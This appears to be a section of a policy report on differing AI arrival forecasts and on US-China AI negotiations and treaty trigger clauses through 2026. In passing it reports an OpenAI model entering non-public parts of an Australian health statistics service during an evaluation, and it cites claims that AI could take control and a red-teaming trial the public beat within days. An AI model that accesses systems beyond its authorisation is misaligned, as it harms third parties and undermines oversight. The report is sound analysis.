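The early date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2040* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35 to 65 per cent chance of happening before 2028.

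Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them puts the first milestone in mid-2028, while the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, puts it in February 2027.

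These forecasts change quickly. In the *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence, before the November jump. A government relying on this group's forecasts would have changed its position substantially within a single round of talks.

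Other close observers moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the first milestone in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts gave in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year for its arrival is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median year of 2047.

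Part of the gap arises because the forecasters were answering different questions. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour, and only if most panellists agree that it exists. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas the panel's dates may allow for regulation and treaties. For bargaining, the date without a slowdown is more useful, because it is the one to expect if the talks fail.

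The panel may also be too slow to update its forecasts. Its median expert expected AI to manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability, by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

### Companies

The dates American companies give for advanced AI cluster around 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, according to its May policy paper, *2028* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks predictions (*The Wire*, 2026).

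The table converts some of these dates into the chance that arrival would fall within a five-year pause starting now. The conversion, which is original to this section, assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival and treats each date as a median. For the panel, it also accounts for the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Chance within five years |
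| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to do all white-collar work | About the end of 2027 | 95% |
| Hassabis | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 75% |
| Superforecasters | AGI on the panel's definition | 2047 | 11% |
| Expert panel | AGI on the panel's definition | 2050 | 10% |

If two governments held the first and last of these beliefs and thought arrival would ruin them both, the earlier formula would give the short-timeline side about 7 per cent of the deal, compared with 21 per cent in the original example. The laboratory experiments suggest that real negotiators would agree to a much less lopsided split.

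Leading Chinese developers also name AGI as their goal, but most give no date for it. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), which draws on interviews with a dozen specialists in September, cites a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came across as devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute adds that AGI is Moonshot's stated goal too, but he calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take it this seriously. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

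Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion in AI capabilities driven by software. She suggests that each side's expectations reflect its existing resources, since China is strong in manufacturing but short of chips.

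There is little direct evidence that expectations about AI differ by country. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One professor from China said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". But several German and British participants were similarly sceptical, so the contrast may be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else.

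### Does Beijing expect arrival later?

Many specialists doubt that Beijing expects AGI soon, or at least think it cares more about applications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the government had made no large investment in it. The government's main programme, "AI+", spreads existing AI through industry and services. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the question as a debate in early 2025 and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case.

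Some Party writing supports this view. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of articles in the Party journal Hongqi Wengao on what people need as AI grows stronger, Yang Jianlei calls AI a new tool of production and rejects the idea that it is a second kind of mind. He wants China to stop imitating the Western habit of piling up computing power and to build on its factories and its many practical uses for AI. He also concedes that China is short of advanced training chips, which may partly explain his preference.

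The strongest evidence on the other side is an article that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published in mid-November 2026. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want, and that this could endanger humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks no Chinese publication of similar standing has warned of the danger in stronger terms. Others read the article as the journal's own opinion. It did not call for a slowdown, and some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

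An earlier episode suggests how to interpret such a phrase. In 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Chinese state media usually clarify major announcements afterwards, as the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out, and a couple of months later a *People's Daily* article explained that the term meant systems able to do several tasks.

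The same check on the November warning gives a mixed result. On 27 November, Qiushi's website published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), an article on building fair global rules for AI. The article describes AI as improving rapidly by itself, with highly uncertain prospects, and insists that it stay under human control, but does not repeat the warning about survival. It calls governance a long-term project and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It would be odd for a government that expected an intelligence explosion within two years to start there.

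*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but it does not mean that Beijing expects AGI late. A government might think AGI could come soon and still doubt that it would change much.

### Washington

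American officials talk more about losing to China than about when advanced AI will arrive. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In Thompson's article, Sheehan says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts that it could, and says nuclear security specialists do too.

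In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order is weak evidence of his AI timeline, since regulators still had 60 days to define the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Outside government, when the American think tank CFR asked 350 foreign policy experts in July what frontier AI would look like in 2035, they agreed on little except that governments were unprepared.

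### What a stated timeline is worth

Companies have reasons to give early dates. The prospect of AGI attracts investors, and Anthropic's paper uses its 2028 date to argue for tighter controls on the chips its Chinese competitors can buy. Anthropic had previously predicted powerful AI by early 2027. A researcher gave that about a 6 per cent chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

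Forecasters seem to discount company claims. Mowshowitz complains that people changed their minds only when METR confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. Statements that go against a company's commercial interest deserve more weight, because people are unlikely to make them only to attract investors. One example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July appeal in which company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for the means to slow automated AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research.

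China has the opposite incentive, because a state that is behind gains by sounding unhurried. Anthropic notes that executives at Chinese AI companies complain about the shortage of chips, while officials and state media call American export controls futile. Anthropic suspects that the officials are trying to influence Washington, though it has its own interest in saying so. Articles in Party journals are probably better evidence, since their main readers are officials at home, but their writers know that foreign analysts now translate them within days.

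Opinions also differ within each government. In early 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. China's industry ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots in a funding round. The AI timeline a delegation assumes may therefore depend on which ministry sends it.

### Spending, chips and secrecy

Spending is harder to fake than public statements, and in ChinaTalk's comparison it supported the sceptical view that China is not racing to build AGI. Alibaba's plan of early 2025, the largest AI infrastructure investment by a private Chinese company, came to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The AGI projects of China's industry ministry aimed for data centres with 1,024 processors, while American companies were building clusters of around 100,000.

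Low spending could also reflect the chip shortage. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. But China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and scattered them across small and often underused sites. Sceptics argue that an investor or official convinced that AGI was imminent would have gathered those chips together. This dispersal is the best behavioural evidence for long Chinese timelines, but it is nearly two years old and predates most of the statements above.

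A second alternative explanation is harder to rule out. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A follower that expects to copy the result within months has little reason to spend heavily on racing, even if it expects AGI in 2028. Its budget would then be as modest as that of a laboratory that doubts AGI is near.

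China's readiness to give models away also suggests that Beijing expects longer timelines. Zhou's (2026) essay on AI and global order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes how Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the full weights of their leading models, so that anyone can run them. In October Moonshot promised to do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which one testing company had ranked above every model except one of Anthropic's. A government that expected the next few models to decide the contest would presumably want to stop these releases. But a company that is behind can also win customers by giving its models away, and Beijing may not consider the current generation dangerous.

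American behaviour does not fully match American statements either. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. If the companies and the White House were sure such a system would arrive around 2028, they would have a strong reason to tighten security first. But tight security slows research, and a company that feared its domestic rivals more than Chinese spies might accept the risk of theft.

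### Dates and danger

Anthropic's and the AI Futures Project's expected dates for decisive AI differ by at most a year or two, but in 2026 they drew nearly opposite conclusions. In May Anthropic wanted the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and talk to China about safety from a position of strength. In November the AI Futures Project's Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that companies are not on track to align the systems they are about to build. Mowshowitz gives later dates than Lifland and colleagues but agrees that there is too little time.

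Chinese optimism about AI may likewise have little to do with timelines. In the newspaper commentary *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, Yu (2026) argues that the people who hold a lethal weapon deserve more fear than the weapon, and attributes Western anxiety to a lack of trust that governments can restrain technology companies. On this view, China can be calmer because its state would step in, whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2050. But Chinese opinion is not uniform. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should be the top priority.

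The American public seems more worried about AI than the president is. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

People who expect AGI to arrive late can still expect AI to cause serious harm well before then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. A government that shares these views has reason to accept common safety rules even if it doubts that AGI is close and sees no need for a pause.

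## Negotiations over AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders have discussed the dangers of AI since November 2023. The talks have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a hotline and a few loosely worded promises. The record is thin, but we can use it for a rough check on bargaining theory because one of the negotiators, President Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, has described how urgent each side thought the matter was. His fullest account is in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times article of May 2026.

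### From Woodside to Peru

Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed the subject in Woodside, California. According to Sullivan, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, privately accepted that the technology called for some cooperation, and they authorised talks between officials. But they expected a long process, and Sullivan thought their urgency was "considerably lower than ours".

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent a large delegation that wanted to talk about AI escaping human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, says that Beijing naturally suspects a trap when Washington proposes to limit any capability.

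The first agreement came that November in Peru, less than two weeks after the election, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. This was a concession by China, which had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* attributes the agreement to some quiet diplomacy and to experts outside government who kept talking when formal contacts had stopped.

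In the Peru statement, the United States also accepted less than it had sought in Geneva. The statement restricts military uses of AI but not how fast companies develop it. That made it easy for two governments with different timelines to agree, because neither wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons, whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2040.

### The Mythos alarm

Three days before he left office, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest. About eighteen months passed between the Peru statement and the next summit at which AI was a serious subject. A government that expected arrival in three years would have put the chance of arrival during that gap at 39 per cent.

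In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and companies, who saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Anthropic itself warned the administration about the model. After meeting the heads of the largest American banks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried enough to recommend that the government review new models before release. The White House then reassured the industry that any review would be voluntary.

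Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some said they might never catch up. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

The United States asked for little at that summit. An official told Semafor that the visit was a chance to "open up a conversation" and see whether a channel should exist (*Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*). Scott Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, thought the moment was much better than in 2024. The governments announced some new channels for consultation, but the sociologist Junmin Wang, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*,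 found the summit nearly fruitless on science and technology. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

### Washington in September

News of a planned AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing came out on 21 July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators interpreted it as a sign of American weakness. They said Washington was asking for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China had signed up 28 countries as AI partners at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. But American officials had raised the idea of a channel in May, before the conference, which weakens this explanation.

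Some outsiders hoped for more than a dialogue. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wanted the two governments to discuss slowing down together. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought neither was ready to, though they still saw plenty to talk about. In China, experts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times argued that the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who refused to stop both aimed to contain China. (The Russian state outlet behind Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) passed this on, so it shows the official line better than it shows Chinese opinion.)

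Officials did most of the negotiating before the leaders met. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, at trade consultations the weekend before the summit, Bessent focused on a channel for reporting incidents. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel through which each government could tell the other about serious incidents.

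The two governments used different names for the dialogue they agreed to hold. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's name, "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and the name announced by China's State Council, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term.

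The larger gap is that neither the United States nor China has said who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

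A case from June shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for notifying Beijing of an incident. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reached individual patients' records. An American official could reasonably decide that Beijing did not need to know, because the system belonged to a third country and the harm was apparently small, or that it did, because a model had entered a government computer system without permission.

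### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

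After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

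Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the Peru statement from nuclear weapons to all major military action. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. For now, it is safer to treat the agreement as an American description of a conversation. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

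### What the companies asked for and did

In July, between the Beijing and Washington summits, company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for the means to slow automated AI research. They expect short timelines but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. This was a shrewd request to make of people with longer timelines, because someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be needed loses little by having the means to carry one out.

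On 29 September, four days after the Washington summit, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

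Auditors might one day help verify a pause, but these terms do not limit how fast anyone trains. Companies that disagree about when advanced AI will arrive could therefore all sign them.

Anthropic went further on its own. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new one for research to make models more capable.

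Anthropic's training delay is the clearest example so far of a short-timeline party making a sacrifice alone. The safety benefit looks small. The AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during the delay, and its announcement binds no other company.

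The delay could still matter as a signal. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and six weeks is about a fifth of that. A Chinese observer who thought Anthropic was alone at the frontier might therefore take the delay seriously, but one who saw several American companies there would conclude that the United States had given up almost nothing. Holding back new models presumably also costs Anthropic revenue, which makes the announcement harder to dismiss as publicity.

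### Did the more worried side ask first and accept less?

The earlier formula predicts that if a party expects advanced AI soon and fears it, that party will settle on worse terms. The Biden administration fits the first half of this prediction. By Sullivan's account, it was the more worried side, and it pressed for a discussion of runaway AI. It ended up with a statement about nuclear weapons, a real agreement but on a different and easier subject.

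The United States did not make larger concessions to get that agreement. China wanted relief from export controls, but the controls stayed, and China relaxed its old reluctance to discuss nuclear matters. The United States got less than it asked for and gave very little. This looks more like two parties dropping an item they could not agree on than one conceding to the other.

Chinese officials may have been less relaxed about AI than they seemed. Sullivan took their low urgency at face value and attributed it to a belief that AI would matter mostly for its uses in industry. Remler doubted that they were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its dangers as they claimed. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials have come to expect China to present itself as behind and win better terms, as many in Washington now think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. If Remler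 is right, the gap in urgency was partly a bargaining position, as theory predicts for a government that would weaken its position by looking anxious.

By the autumn of 2026 it was no longer clear which side was more worried. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi insisted on human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Yet Bessent pushed hardest for the AI communication channel. Sullivan says that Chinese urgency has increased, but this is weaker evidence than his account of 2023 and 2024 because he had been out of government for more than a year when he said it.

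In July, Chinese commentators concluded from a mere request for talks that Washington was losing its lead, so asking did have the drawback expected from the signalling argument. Officials in Washington who noticed this would have had one more reason to ask for little.

### Did agreement follow when beliefs converged?

The order of events in 2026 fits this prediction well. One model alarmed people in both countries within weeks, the two governments began to explore a channel, and about four months later they agreed on one. In 2024, when only the Americans were anxious, the Geneva talks failed.

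However, the beliefs that converged in 2026 were about present danger. Mythos showed officials what AI could already do to a bank, but that can frighten a government without changing its view of when AI will transform the economy. There is little sign that Washington and Beijing came closer on that timing. Even agreement on an early date might not have helped if both sides expected to win.

The Peru statement also came before any convergence, and it is at least as concrete as anything signed since. The table compares what the governments agreed to with what they left out.

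| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What one side wanted and did not get | Does the agreed term depend on the arrival date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, 2024 | Nothing of substance | US: serious talks on loss of control. China: relief from export controls | – |
| Peru, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same two items | Hardly |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | China: looser chip controls | A little, since early arrival means more incidents |
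| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", undefined; by Bessent's account, humans in military decisions | China: looser chip controls | Hardly |

Every term in the second column is worth having on either a three-year or a fifteen-year forecast. The value of a pause, a cap or a shared speed limit differs greatly between the two forecasts, and neither government has publicly offered the other any of these. This is consistent with the idea that disagreement about timelines blocks only the agreements whose value depends on timelines. It is not strong evidence, though, because the terms in the second column also require governments to give up little.

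### Cheap talks, chips, the lead and politics

Most of this record can be explained without reference to timelines, because the measures required little of either country. A hotline leaves both free to race, so each keeps whatever it expects to get without a deal and gains a small benefit, which makes the surplus positive for almost any pair of beliefs. Fearon's point about enforcement also applies. A government gives up little by promising human involvement in military decisions if nobody can check, so the ease with which the presidents agreed on it is weak evidence of their intentions. Sullivan's answer to this kind of criticism is that direct dialogue between governments is worth having "even if it is quite modest at first". He may well be right, but a modest start gives observers little evidence of how the parties would behave once restraint required larger sacrifices.

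Export controls explain why nothing more ambitious followed. China brought them up in 2024, and in 2026 the United States tightened them three days before a summit. Bessent told CNBC that the rule on military decisions was unrelated to competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States has therefore not offered the most obvious trade, chips in return for limits.

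This explanation depends partly on timelines, though. Suppose that Chinese chipmakers need eight years to catch up. (Bessent put the gap at "probably many years".) A government that expects advanced AI in three years on average would put the chance of it arriving while the controls still hurt China at 93 per cent. For a government that expects it in fifteen, the figure is 41 per cent. An American government that is confident of winning should therefore demand much more in return for relaxing the controls if its timeline is short. One with a long timeline has less to protect, although it might keep the controls anyway for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

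The American lead would explain Trump's position even if everyone agreed on AI timelines. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The lead may also explain the change in China, where laboratories short of chips and money had just seen Mythos. A country that thinks it may never catch up expects less from the race and gains more from rules that bind the leader. That would make Beijing more interested in talks even if its timeline had not changed, and it explains the rise in urgency that Sullivan noticed at least as well as a change in timeline would.

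Domestic politics shaped the timing of the September channel and the Accord. They came within a few days of each other, about five weeks before the midterm elections and after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. Both let the administration show concern without limiting anyone. There was little else to announce in Shenzhen because the tariff talks had not finished, and Bessent listed the rule on military AI among the trip's main achievements.

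The strongest evidence that domestic politics affected the talks is the change of president in January 2025. The new administration inherited the same intelligence about AI and the same Chinese counterparts, but it let the talks lapse. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May 2026 that American policymakers still had almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win by going faster. Officials who think this way may expect the same arrival date as Sullivan did. But the United States seems to have moved from fearing arrival towards expecting to win, and by the earlier formula that change alone would make it demand more.

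## Treaty and company clauses that depend on later events

Since 2023, the United States and China have signed only terms whose value depends little on whether advanced AI arrives in three years or fifteen. A trigger clause, which takes effect only if a stated event occurs, might let them go further, because each side judges the clause by its own forecast. A government that doubts the event will happen can accept the clause believing it has promised very little, even if the other expects the event and thinks it has gained a lot.

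### A bet between two forecasters

Suppose government A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that some AI system will pass an agreed capability test by the end of 2028, and government B puts the chance at 10 per cent. A compute cap would cost B 10 whenever it applied. It would be worth 10 to A, after subtracting what A itself gave up, but only if AI reaches the tested level, because A sees no danger below it. (The numbers are invented.)

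If the cap starts today, B loses 10 and A expects to gain 7, so A cannot compensate B and still expect to benefit. If the cap starts only when a system passes the test, A still expects to gain 7, but B expects to lose only 1. Both then expect to be better off if A pays B any amount between 1 and 7.

| Deal | A expects | B expects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap starts now | 7 | −10 | −3 |
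| Cap starts if a system passes | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| The same, and A pays B 4 at signing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The same, but A pays B 5 in 2028 only if no system has passed | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9 |

The last row does best because the payment also depends on the test. A thinks it will probably never have to pay the 5, and B is almost sure of receiving it.

The whole gain comes from the disagreement. If both governments put the chance at 70 per cent, or both at 10, the clause would be worth as much to A as it cost B, and there would be nothing to share. Both are therefore willing to sign now, but one will later regret it and have a reason to break the deal. By the end of 2028, either B will be living under a cap that costs it more than A paid, or A will have paid for a cap that never started.

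It also works only if A fears what the test measures. A government that expects to win the race would not give up anything for a cap at any date.

A trigger clause can also remove the reason to wait for a capability review. In the earlier example, each government expected a review to entitle it to three-quarters of the deal, so the talks stalled for almost two years. If they signed at once and agreed to give three-quarters to whichever side the review later showed to be ahead, each would still expect three-quarters, and the restraint would begin immediately.

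### Defining the event

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a trigger clause for almost seven years. Under the 2019 version, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. According to Futurism, some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI. Microsoft may also have agreed because it doubted that AGI would arrive, but its weak bargaining position explains the concession just as well.

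*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause's definition of AGI changed. OpenAI's own definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, was too vague for a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced it with systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. Despite the dollar figure, the new definition still relied on a forecast, because the systems only had to be capable of earning the money, by a method of calculation that Microsoft had to approve (The Decoder, *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*).

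By 2025 the two chief executives disagreed openly about how close AGI was. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that it was within sight. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed this as hype and proposed a different test, that the world economy grow by 10 per cent a year. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and withheld its approval for OpenAI's restructuring. The negotiators also discussed replacing AGI in the clause with superintelligence, which would have set a later trigger.

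The settlement announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and it reduced what a declaration would change (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research methods, though the research rights would end by 2030 regardless. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the revenue payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). Willison reads this as the end of the clause.

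OpenAI and Microsoft therefore replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates when AGI had begun to look possible. OpenAI had other reasons to drop the clause, since the new terms let it sell through any cloud provider and capped what it owed Microsoft. Still, the two companies could not keep a definition of AGI that both trusted, even with lawyers, courts and a shared interest in success.

A narrower test is easier to agree on but may not measure the danger. Finke describes a safety trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first trial would have relaxed its limits too early.

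### Hiding the event, or hurrying it

Once the clause is in force, B saves 10 if a system that could pass the test never takes it, so B's laboratories might keep their best model internal or submit a weaker version. If A thinks B would hide half of all passes, the clause is worth 3.5 to A instead of 7. A deal is still possible, but A will pay less and will want inspections, which also have costs.

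Microsoft's experience suggests that hiding capability is easy, even from a partner with much more access than a rival government would have. Microsoft had a contractual right to OpenAI's technology, and its executives met constantly with OpenAI's. Yet The Decoder reported that the head of Microsoft's AI division complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations, and that selective sharing left his teams struggling to understand how the newest models reasoned.

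Conversely, a party that gains from the event may be tempted to bring it about. A gains 10 when the cap starts, so it benefits from an easy test and a lenient grader. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and its executives reportedly discussed doing so by releasing an AI coding agent. Finke sees the same danger in clauses that loosen limits if AI causes no serious incidents, because anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

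In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body would test models that countries declare and use the results to revise the limits. To detect undeclared work, the draft relies on each side's intelligence services, asylum for whistleblowers and challenge inspections, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own site.

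### Leaving before the event

The sceptic's forecast can change. Suppose A pays B 4 at signing, and a year later B learns that its own laboratories are close to passing the test. The cap is about to cost B 10, so B has a strong incentive to keep the money and withdraw. If A expects that B will always foresee a pass in time to withdraw, the clause is worth nothing to A, however likely A thinks a pass is.

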